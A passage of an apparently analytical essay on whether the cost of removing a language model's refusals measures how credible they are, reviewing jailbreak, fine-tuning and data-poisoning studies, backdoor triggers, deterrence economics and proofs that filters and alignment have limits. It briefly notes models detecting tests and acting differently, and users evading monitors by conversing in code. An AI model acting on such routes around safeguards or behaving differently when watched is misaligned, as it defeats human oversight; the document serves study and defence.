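The largest model has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest. Each attempt at the gradient attack takes the equivalent of more than 100 passes through the target model, so size alone could multiply the compute per attempt by up to 15. If the prompts are about equally long, a 20-fold rise in compute means the attack also needed at least a third more attempts per request (20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.33). Much of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is clearer evidence that the larger model's refusals resist this attack better.

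The 2.8-fold rise in compute for the template attack is harder to interpret because the totals include the judge. The judge is always the same eight-billion-weight model, so its compute stays roughly fixed while the target's grows. As an invented example, suppose an answer takes 1 unit of compute on the small model and 15 on the large one, and judging it takes 7. Compute per attempt then rises from 8 units to 22, or 2.75-fold, so a rise of this size is possible without any extra attempts. Without the judge, the rise would be closer to 15-fold, again with no change in how well the model refuses. The success rate barely moved, so size gave little protection against this attack.

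Repeating the experiment on a second set of requests produced similar rises of 19.8-fold for the gradient attack and 2.7-fold for the template attack. The two sets share some requests, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

Someone who attacks a hosted model through prompts pays the listed price to the company that runs it. Extra computation inside the model costs the attacker more only if the company charges more for it.

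### Size alone is an unreliable defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of their tests used classifiers, which sort text into two categories, such as spam and not spam. Even tiny models can do this well, and a wrong label clearly means the attack succeeded. Refusal is harder to study across such a wide range because, of the chat models they tried, only those with at least 3 billion weights refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack.

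The researchers tested classifiers from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia's ten research models were all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so the family is well suited to isolating the effect of size. Qwen2.5 is more capable, but its developer has published less about its training. The attacks added a short string of text to each input, and the researchers counted how often this turned a correct label into a wrong one.

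Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

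The chat versions of Qwen2.5 did resist harmful requests better with each increase in size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. The trend fits the gradient-attack results of Ehghaghi and colleagues, but both teams used the same model family, so their agreement is weak evidence about models from other developers.

To compare attack costs fairly across sizes, Howe and colleagues divided the compute spent on an attack by the compute spent on pretraining the target. If an attack runs A tokens through a model with N weights, and the developer pretrained the model on D tokens, then approximately:

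attack compute ÷ pretraining compute = 2NA ÷ 6ND = A ÷ 3D

The number of weights cancels out of the fraction, and D is the same for every Pythia model, so if a larger one takes a higher fraction to break, the attacker has had to process more text as well as run a bigger model. One millionth of Pythia's pretraining compute corresponds to about 900,000 tokens. Breaking a larger model usually takes a higher fraction of its pretraining compute, though not for every combination of family, task and attack. The number of attack steps rose less consistently with size. Larger Pythia models took more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

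### Adversarial training and the race between attacker and defender

A model can become harder to break when the developer trains it against attacks. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

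Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, which means they learned more from each example. They still used more compute in total, because each round takes more compute on a bigger model.

Before adversarial training, an attack on Pythia's spam classifiers that used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

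Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. For each size of Pythia, they plotted the compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of spam-classification examples against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means:

attack compute needed ∝ (adversarial training compute)<sup>s</sup>

With a slope of 1, the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size tested, so at any fixed size the defender's compute grows faster than the attacker's. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total, though. A developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker in this experiment has to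 run the attack again for each input.

The argument that defenders could eventually win depends on comparing models of different sizes. With the same amount of adversarial training, a larger model takes more compute to attack, so its line sits higher. A developer who increases both model size and adversarial training can therefore catch up with the attacker, even if the attacker has the advantage at every fixed size. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the developer quadruples adversarial training, which doubles the compute needed for an attack. If moving to a larger model then triples that compute, the attacker needs six times as much as before, while adversarial training has increased only fourfold. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the lines keep shifting this way, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it.

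That is a long extrapolation from a plot that covers one model family with at most 11.6 billion weights, one task and one success rate. It also assumes that the attacker keeps using the attack the defender trained against. When the researchers changed the attack slightly, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less, which supports the view that size helps the defender. A bigger change to the attack defeated the protection at every size. The slopes also became worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

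Defenders also have some room to improve. Howe and colleagues point out that their way of generating attacks for training is inefficient, and that real developers combine several defences. Their results apply most directly to the filters around a hosted model, because those filters are also classifiers. The results are weaker evidence about a large chat model's refusals, and they don't cover an attacker who can retrain the model.

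### Springing back to pretraining

For fine-tuning attacks, most of the evidence suggests the opposite. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model to compress text by giving short codes to the tokens the model expects. A token the model gives probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that text.

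A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to handle several datasets at once, it achieves the shortest total code by favouring the largest, since saving a bit per token matters more over a trillion tokens than over a million. Ji and colleagues then consider what happens when someone adds a small new dataset. They derive that the model's fit to each of the existing datasets worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

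loss of fit to a dataset ∝ 1 ÷ size of that dataset

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiff spring a little and the loose one a lot. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a little further fine-tuning should damage the safety training roughly 10,000 times as fast as it damages what the model learned in pretraining. This would help explain why an attacker can remove refusals with a hundred examples and leave the model's general abilities almost intact.

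The derivation simplifies heavily. It treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, but developers train in stages, with safety training near the end. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of text, which Ji and colleagues name as the main weakness of their theory. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore useful for intuition but not as a prediction. The formula depends on the amount of data, not directly on model size, so the evidence for the claim about larger models comes from experiments.

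Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to move a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three base models on each of three datasets and saved three copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is only modest support for elasticity, because the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

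In another set of experiments, which resembles an attack more closely, the researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended up lower. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off, as expected if the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour.

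Ji and colleagues also found that the initial fall was faster in larger models, comparing Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was also faster in models with more pretraining, based on versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Both trends suggest that attackers will need fewer examples as developers train larger models on more data. However, Ji and colleagues didn't work out how many fewer, and they leave the exact relationship between size and elasticity to later research.

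Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found further evidence that models revert toward their pretrained behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of 3,000 harmless examples. On Qwen, the examples that produced the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with moderate gradients raised it only to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left the model's answers closer to those of the pretrained version. The study supports the mechanism but doesn't test the effect of size, because all its models had between 4 and 8 billion weights.

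### Larger models learn harmful behaviour from less data

A model that learns faster from any data would also lose its refusals faster, with or without elasticity. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, measured this speed on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, at most 100 (2%) of them harmful. The harmful examples were answers to harmful requests in one version of the data, politically biased articles in another, and insecure code meant to appear only in a certain year in a third.

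Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. For harmful requests, the researchers' regression gives a slope of 0.063 on the logarithm of model size after five passes through the data. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias. For insecure code, it was also positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

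Google's Gemma 2 series went against the trend: its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for harmful requests. They suggest that Google's training may have made the larger versions unusually robust, or that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant on all three datasets by the end of training. But leaving out a series after seeing its results makes the trend look more consistent than it is, and Gemma 2 shows that a larger model doesn't have to be more vulnerable.

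An attacker can also plant harmful examples in data that someone else will use for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies how many documents this takes. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. On that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because developers train them on more text, so the attacker has to plant more documents.

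Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it didn't work at all. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

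The number of documents an attacker needed therefore stayed about the same while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold. Larger models may learn enough from each document to make up for any dilution. The effect of dilution also seems weak, since halving or doubling the clean text for the two smallest models made little difference.

Making a model produce gibberish doesn't break a commitment, however. The evidence about refusals comes from separate fine-tuning tests on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the trigger made the model answer harmful requests. Success again depended on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. These tests varied the amount of data but not the size of the model. Souly and colleagues also didn't check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training,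 though in one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

An attack on a larger model can take more computation even if it needs fewer examples. If the model has ten times as many weights and the attacker needs half as many examples, the training takes five times as much computation. But the examples would cost half as much to write, and for several of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier, the data cost more than the computation.

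### Longer reasoning at answer time

A developer can also use more compute on each answer without making the model larger, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it replies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models. More reasoning made a variety of attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks. They also found important exceptions in which extra reasoning didn't help, and new attacks aimed specifically at reasoning models.

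Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. But they also found that longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps. The two studies are compatible because the benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. A company can hide the reasoning of a model it hosts, but someone who has downloaded a model can read every step and cut the reasoning short, so the benefit is much less dependable for open weights.

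*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already robust, and that differences in size didn't explain the pattern. It proposes that reasoning helps a model apply its safety rules only if the attack resembles something in the model's training data. If so, longer reasoning can increase the effect of adversarial training but is a poor substitute for it. Longer reasoning also makes every honest customer's answer slower and more expensive, while the developer pays for training only once.

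### Why the findings conflict

AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in success rates. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company has put into them. More capable models can be easier to attack if their defences don't keep up. For example, a user and a model might converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

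This result and the trend that Howe and colleagues found after adversarial training come from different kinds of comparison, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Howe and colleagues gave models of every size the same kind of training. AISI compared finished models by capability instead of size, and the developers had put very different amounts of effort into protecting them. Such large differences in effort could easily hide a modest benefit from size. AISI's comparison is more relevant to someone choosing between real products, and it gives no reason to assume that the more capable model is better protected.

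The results on adversarial training and on harmful fine-tuning also look contradictory, since larger models seem both easier to make robust and easier to make harmful. The simplest explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, harmful or not. The developer benefits from this as long as nobody else can train the model, but once the weights are public, an attacker can train it last and benefit instead. Bowen and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their own results, but they note that safety training in particular may instead be easier to remove from larger models. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether larger models learn harmless new behaviour faster by the same margin, which Bowen and colleagues leave to future work.

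### What the attacker gains from a larger model

Even if larger models took more effort to break, they would also be worth more to an attacker. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure this with what they call the safety gap, the increase in a model's dangerous capability when someone removes its safeguards. They estimate dangerous capability as:

dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of harmful requests answered

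The accuracy is measured on weapons-related multiple-choice questions like those used to test TAR. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The share of harmful requests that models answer is measured on a separate set of openly dangerous questions.

For example, suppose an attack raises the share of harmful requests answered from 10% to 90% in two models. If the smaller model gets 40% of the knowledge questions right and the larger one 80%, their safety gaps are 0.32 and 0.64. The attack removed the same proportion of refusals from both, but the attacker gained twice as much from the larger model.

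Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights and found that it widened with size. Their main fine-tuning attack used only 51 harmful requests with answers. Their measure, multiple-choice accuracy, is crude because even a model that guesses at random will seem to have some dangerous capability. It also doesn't show whether a model can give instructions that work. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic requests with answers checked by experts, but they know of no such dataset and warn that publishing one could be dangerous.

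The extra compute needed to fine-tune a larger model is small compared with this gain. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for fine-tuning, ten passes over 100 examples of 512 tokens each would cost about 7 cents on a model with 8 billion weights and about $2.56 on one with 300 billion. The larger model also needs more hardware at once. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion weights on a single machine with eight high-end chips, which would rent for $24 an hour at the same assumed price. Beyond that size, an attacker would need several machines or a way to compress the model, and the toolkit doesn't support either.

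## Whether cost is the right measure of credibility

Economists call a commitment credible when people have good reason to expect it to hold. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to accept $16,000. Refusing to go higher achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would now cost them $22,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

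The bet works because the forfeit is larger than anything the buyer could gain by giving in. At a price just above $16,000, giving in is worth almost $4,000 to the buyer, so a forfeit of $4,000 or more is enough. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still gain by paying $16,500, and the seller could hold out for that price. Schelling also describes a buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months. The agent has no power to pay more, so no penalty is necessary. Both arrangements work only if the seller knows about them.

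A commitment is credible, then, if breaking it is impossible or costs more than it gains. A model's refusal differs from the buyer's bet in that the developer makes the rule and somebody else bears the cost of breaking it. A closer comparison is the plate-glass window of a jewellery store, which Schelling borrows from the writer Walter Lippmann. Anyone can break the glass, but not without causing an uproar. Monitors and bans protect a hosted model in the same way, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can break its refusals without anyone noticing.

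### The case for cost

The case for measuring credibility by attack cost rests on the claims that attackers have limited means, that they compare the cost of an attack with what they expect to gain, and that no known training makes a refusal impossible to remove. If all this is true, the best a developer can do is make the attack cost more than it is worth. Ehghaghi and colleagues reason this way. They expect real attackers to choose attacks by return on investment, and they suggest that developers aim for a minimum price that deters realistic attackers instead of aiming for perfect robustness.

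The condition for deterring an attacker is:

attack cost > increase in the chance of success × value of success

Suppose a fraudster hopes to steal $50,000, and a jailbroken model would raise the chance of success by two percentage points. The jailbreak is worth $1,000 to them, so they would pay $300 for it but not $14,000. FAR.AI put the price of jailbreaking the two strongest models it assessed above $14,000. The fraudster would also have to weigh the risk of punishment against the expected gain.

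*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed the same standard for ordinary software, defining the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. By this standard, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. Schechter hoped the measure would help secure products sell, since customers had no way to compare products' security and developers had little reason to invest in it.

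Schechter would find the price of breaking a product by offering rewards for flaws. If a company offers $5,000 for a flaw in a competitor's product and somebody supplies one, a criminal could have bought it for the same sum, so the product costs at most $5,000 to break. To set a lower limit for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that a break costs at least the reward. A lower limit would be valuable for language models, because attack tests set only upper limits.

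The lower limit holds only if skilled people expect to make money from the search. Someone who can't predict how many hours a jailbreak will take to find may never start, and an attacker who finds one easily may prefer to use it rather than report it. The method also depends on fixing the jailbreaks that are found, so it can't set a limit for an open-weight model after release. Ozment (2004) argues that Schechter's scheme is best understood as an auction and uses auction theory to make it more efficient, but still finds fundamental problems with it.

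### Shared costs

The deterrence condition assumes that each attacker pays the full cost alone. But a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs only $14 per person if 1,000 people share it. Schechter acknowledged in a footnote that security that costs $1,000 to break protects $100 only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Developers of hosted models can limit how many people share a jailbreak by blocking it. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find, and each person who uses it has a 1% chance of revealing it to the developer, who then blocks it at once. The jailbreak lasts for 100 users on average, so it costs them $140 each. If it is worth $100 to each user, the group loses money. If the chance of detection is only 0.5% per user, the cost falls to $70 each and the group profits. Faster detection can therefore deter attackers again even if jailbreaks become no harder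 to find.

With open weights, nobody can block the attack, so the cost per user keeps falling as more people share it. The number of people who might want to share it also matters. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, treat the risk to a system as depending on both the number of potential adversaries and the expected cost of finding a flaw. The same $14,000 price therefore protects a model better against ten potential attackers than against ten thousand.

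### The weakest model

Attackers can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole market depends heavily on the weakest capable models that attackers can access.

Suppose a criminal hopes to make $1 million. Help from a capable, well-protected model would raise the chance of success by three percentage points, and help from a less capable, poorly protected one by two.

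| Model | Value of its help | Cost of a jailbreak | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | $30,000 | $14,000 | $16,000 |
| Poorly protected | $20,000 | $300 | $19,700 |

The criminal chooses the poorly protected model, although breaking the other one would also be profitable. This happens whenever breaking the other model costs more than $10,300. The safeguard prevents only one of the three percentage points of added risk, because the criminal still gets the other two from the poorly protected model. One model's commitment can therefore be entirely credible and still do little to prevent the harm it forbids.

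Two replies partly defend cost as a measure of credibility. The most capable models can be the best protected, and the high cost of removing their commitments then keeps their extra capability away from attackers. Developers can also make commitments more costly to remove from the least protected models. FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists the attacks a leading model should withstand and relies only on defences that other developers already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models and domains to test most closely.

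Such a standard can do little about open-weight models, because removing their refusals often costs less than $250. Once an open-weight model can provide the same dangerous help as a hosted one, that help effectively costs only as much as removing the open-weight model's refusals, however strong the hosted model's refusals are.

### Attackers who don't weigh money

Schechter's rule covers only attackers who want financial gain. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that the world contains enough malicious people, including terrorist groups, to make attempts at mass harm likely. Someone who would give everything they have to succeed won't stop because the attack is a bad bargain. The only price that stops them is one they can't pay:

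attack cost > attacker's budget

A price of $14,000 might stop a lone teenager but not a well-funded group. Such a group may find it harder to recruit someone with the right skills, or to finish before the police notice, than to raise the money. A single dollar figure doesn't show these difficulties.

Some people break models without expecting to profit. FAR.AI, for example, drew most of its toolkit from techniques that others had already released for free. An attacker motivated by curiosity or status may enjoy the work that this measure counts as a cost. If they publish their method, criminals who would never have paid the one-off cost of developing it can use it too.

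Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. Schelling's buyer gains nothing from a secret bet, and a safeguard doesn't deter attackers who wrongly expect to break it easily. They will try anyway, and some may succeed by luck. Publishing what it costs to remove each model's safeguards corrects this mistake, but it also shows attackers which model is cheapest to attack.

### HAWK and falling prices

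The estimated work needed to break a system can also fall after experts have spent years checking the estimate. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers submitted it to a NIST process for choosing new signature schemes that quantum computers couldn't break, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a much faster attack on HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Cryptographers had thought that recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, would take about 2<sup>64</sup> operations. The new attack takes about 2<sup>38</sup>, which is roughly 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that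 HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, so larger keys remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the original strength. But larger keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Nobody had deployed it, so no real messages were at risk.

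According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the most worrying part is that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The reviewers therefore had the tools to find the weakness, and their failure to find it was weaker evidence of strength than it seemed.

A refusal doesn't rest on a hard mathematical problem, and testers usually have hours or weeks to test it, not years. Fine-tuning prices have already fallen sharply as methods improved. Models that can search for weaknesses on their own could also make jailbreaks cheaper, so a measured attack cost needs regular retesting.

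Some reviewed estimates of an attack's difficulty hold up better. Anthropic's model also attacked the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, which NIST adopted in 2001. It improved the best attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack doesn't affect the full cipher, and even against the weakened version, the attacker would first have to persuade the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing.

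The size of the margin explains much of this difference. An attack that needs an astronomical number of operations is still impractical after a thousandfold improvement, but the same improvement would turn a $14,000 jailbreak into a $14 one. Attack costs for language models are therefore useful for comparing today's products, but few are so high that the attack would still be impractical after one such improvement.

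### Delay as a benefit

A commitment that eventually becomes easier to remove can still be useful if society uses the time before then to adapt. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, the period between when defenders can see what a leading model makes possible and when the same capability becomes widely available. AISI uses the same idea to argue for strong safeguards on leading systems, even though it has broken every system it has tested.

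Toner argues that permanently denying people access to an AI capability would become both intrusive and ineffective. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

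Toner therefore proposes using the buffer to make attacks less harmful. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power grid operators improve their security. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urge governments to add measures that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread.

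Removing a safeguard therefore has to cost more than the attack is worth only until the other defences are ready. If DNA screening takes 18 months to set up, a safeguard that holds for two years is good enough, even if anyone can break it after that. There would be a year without protection if the safeguard held for only six months.

The buffer may be short. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A closed model's safeguards can't delay a capability much longer than that if open-weight developers keep publishing models that are easy to alter. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer. Delay is a good reason to raise attack costs, but its value depends on how other people use the time.

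### What impossibility would take

Someone could still object that a rule anyone can pay to remove was never a commitment. On this view, a developer should look for a refusal that nobody can remove, just as Schelling's agent cannot pay more than $16,000. Most cryptography doesn't meet this standard either, because its security also depends on how much it would cost to break.

A public-key system, which lets strangers communicate securely, relies on a calculation that is easy to do and apparently very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but every published method for recovering them from the product is slow on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* argues that too few people have studied even the older problems for anyone to be certain.

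A one-time pad, which scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message, is impossible to break without the key, no matter how much computation an attacker has. But both sides must share the whole key in advance and never reuse it.

Ordinary cryptography is strong in practice because the defender can double the attacker's work while adding very little to their own. No known way of training refusals gives the defender this large an advantage. In the classifier tests by Howe and colleagues, the attacker's computation grew more slowly than the defender's.

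Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on what training can achieve against prompts. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

model = α × badly behaved component + (1 − α) × well-behaved component

The share α is tiny after good training, but a prompt can shift the model's continuation towards the bad component if it contains sentences more typical of that component than of the good one. Each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e<sup>β</sup>, where β measures how different the two components are. The odds start at about α, so after n sentences they are about αe<sup>βn</sup>, and the two components are equally likely when n = ln(1/α) ÷ β.

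The full theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's level, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its length in sentences is:

prompt length = [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] ÷ β

Suppose training has reduced α to about two in a billion, so that ln(1/α) is 20, and β is 10. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives (20 + 4.6 + 1.4) ÷ 10 = 2.6 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only about 0.7 of a sentence. In an experiment on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the researchers estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, and it changed at a similar length.

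Cost therefore still matters under the proof, because better training makes the attacker write a longer prompt. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model. Discouragingly, though, the required length grows slowly as training improves. They also found signs that safety training increases β, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

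The theorem assumes that real models divide into two components, one of them bad, that the two stay different enough as the prompt grows, and that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt. Researchers can't extract such components from a model, so the team used a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in for the bad one. They tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from giving instructions for a weapon. A prompt's length also doesn't measure the effort needed to find it. The result is good evidence that making bad behaviour rare isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much effort it would take to overcome any particular refusal.

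### Limits on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a developer can't always compensate for an unreliable model by surrounding it with reliable filters. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

A small example uses the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77. The puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. But someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The answer is therefore 2<sup>4</sup> = 16, which takes only two squarings. If the primes are so large that nobody else can work them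 out, the creator can choose how long everyone else will need.

Ball and colleagues consider a harmful request that someone has locked in a time-lock puzzle and disguised as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no such filter can reliably tell the disguised prompt from a harmless one.

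The theorem proves only that some models defeat every fast filter. The model in the proof is contrived, because it contains a procedure for finding and solving the puzzles. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that handle digital money) that people considered a theoretical curiosity until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

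The theorem also assumes that the filter can't access the model's internal activity when a user sends a prompt. Anthropic's newer classifiers use that activity, so the proof doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter pointless, since a developer who could trust one might as well use it in place of the model, but a developer might still pay for one on the most dangerous topics. In that case, the theorem implies that the defender may have to pay for as much computation to filter reliably as to run the model itself.

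They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It matters less for bomb instructions, which an expert can recognise.

Neither paper needs to consider an attacker who holds the weights, since that attacker can switch off the filters and retrain the model. In all these cases the useful question is still how much each side has to spend. Demanding that an attack be impossible makes most sense where a single success could kill thousands of people. In such cases the value term in the deterrence condition far exceeds any measured price, and a developer may do better to withhold the weights or leave the dangerous knowledge out of training.

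### What the price leaves out

Attack cost measures how well a rule resists people trying to break it, but a rule can also fail when nobody is attacking. A model working alone on a long task might conclude that its rule doesn't apply in this case, and the attack cost of that failure is zero. Schelling saw the same weakness in threats. A threat is less credible if the person making it could later rationalise their way out, so he advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible. The right measure of this kind of failure is how often it happens in ordinary use, and a model with a very high attack cost could still do badly on it.

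Tests may not reveal the true rate if the model behaves differently during testing. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, but in a few cases models detected the test and acted differently. Ball and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and others in which some models followed their training objectives in only some situations.

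The cost of removing a rule also doesn't show whether the rule covers the right cases. A rule against answering any chemistry question might be very hard to break, but it would make the model useless to a chemistry teacher. Ball and colleagues rule out this kind of overblocking by requiring a filter to accept nearly all innocent prompts. A published attack cost needs a similar check, such as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

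Making a rule firmer can make its coverage worse. Schelling recommends attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, rather than to intentions, such as planning to use it, because visible acts leave less to argue about. A rule against discussing a list of named chemicals is firm in this way, but it also blocks a safety officer who asks about one of them and misses a new compound that isn't on the list. A rule against helping with weapons handles both cases better but leaves more room for argument.

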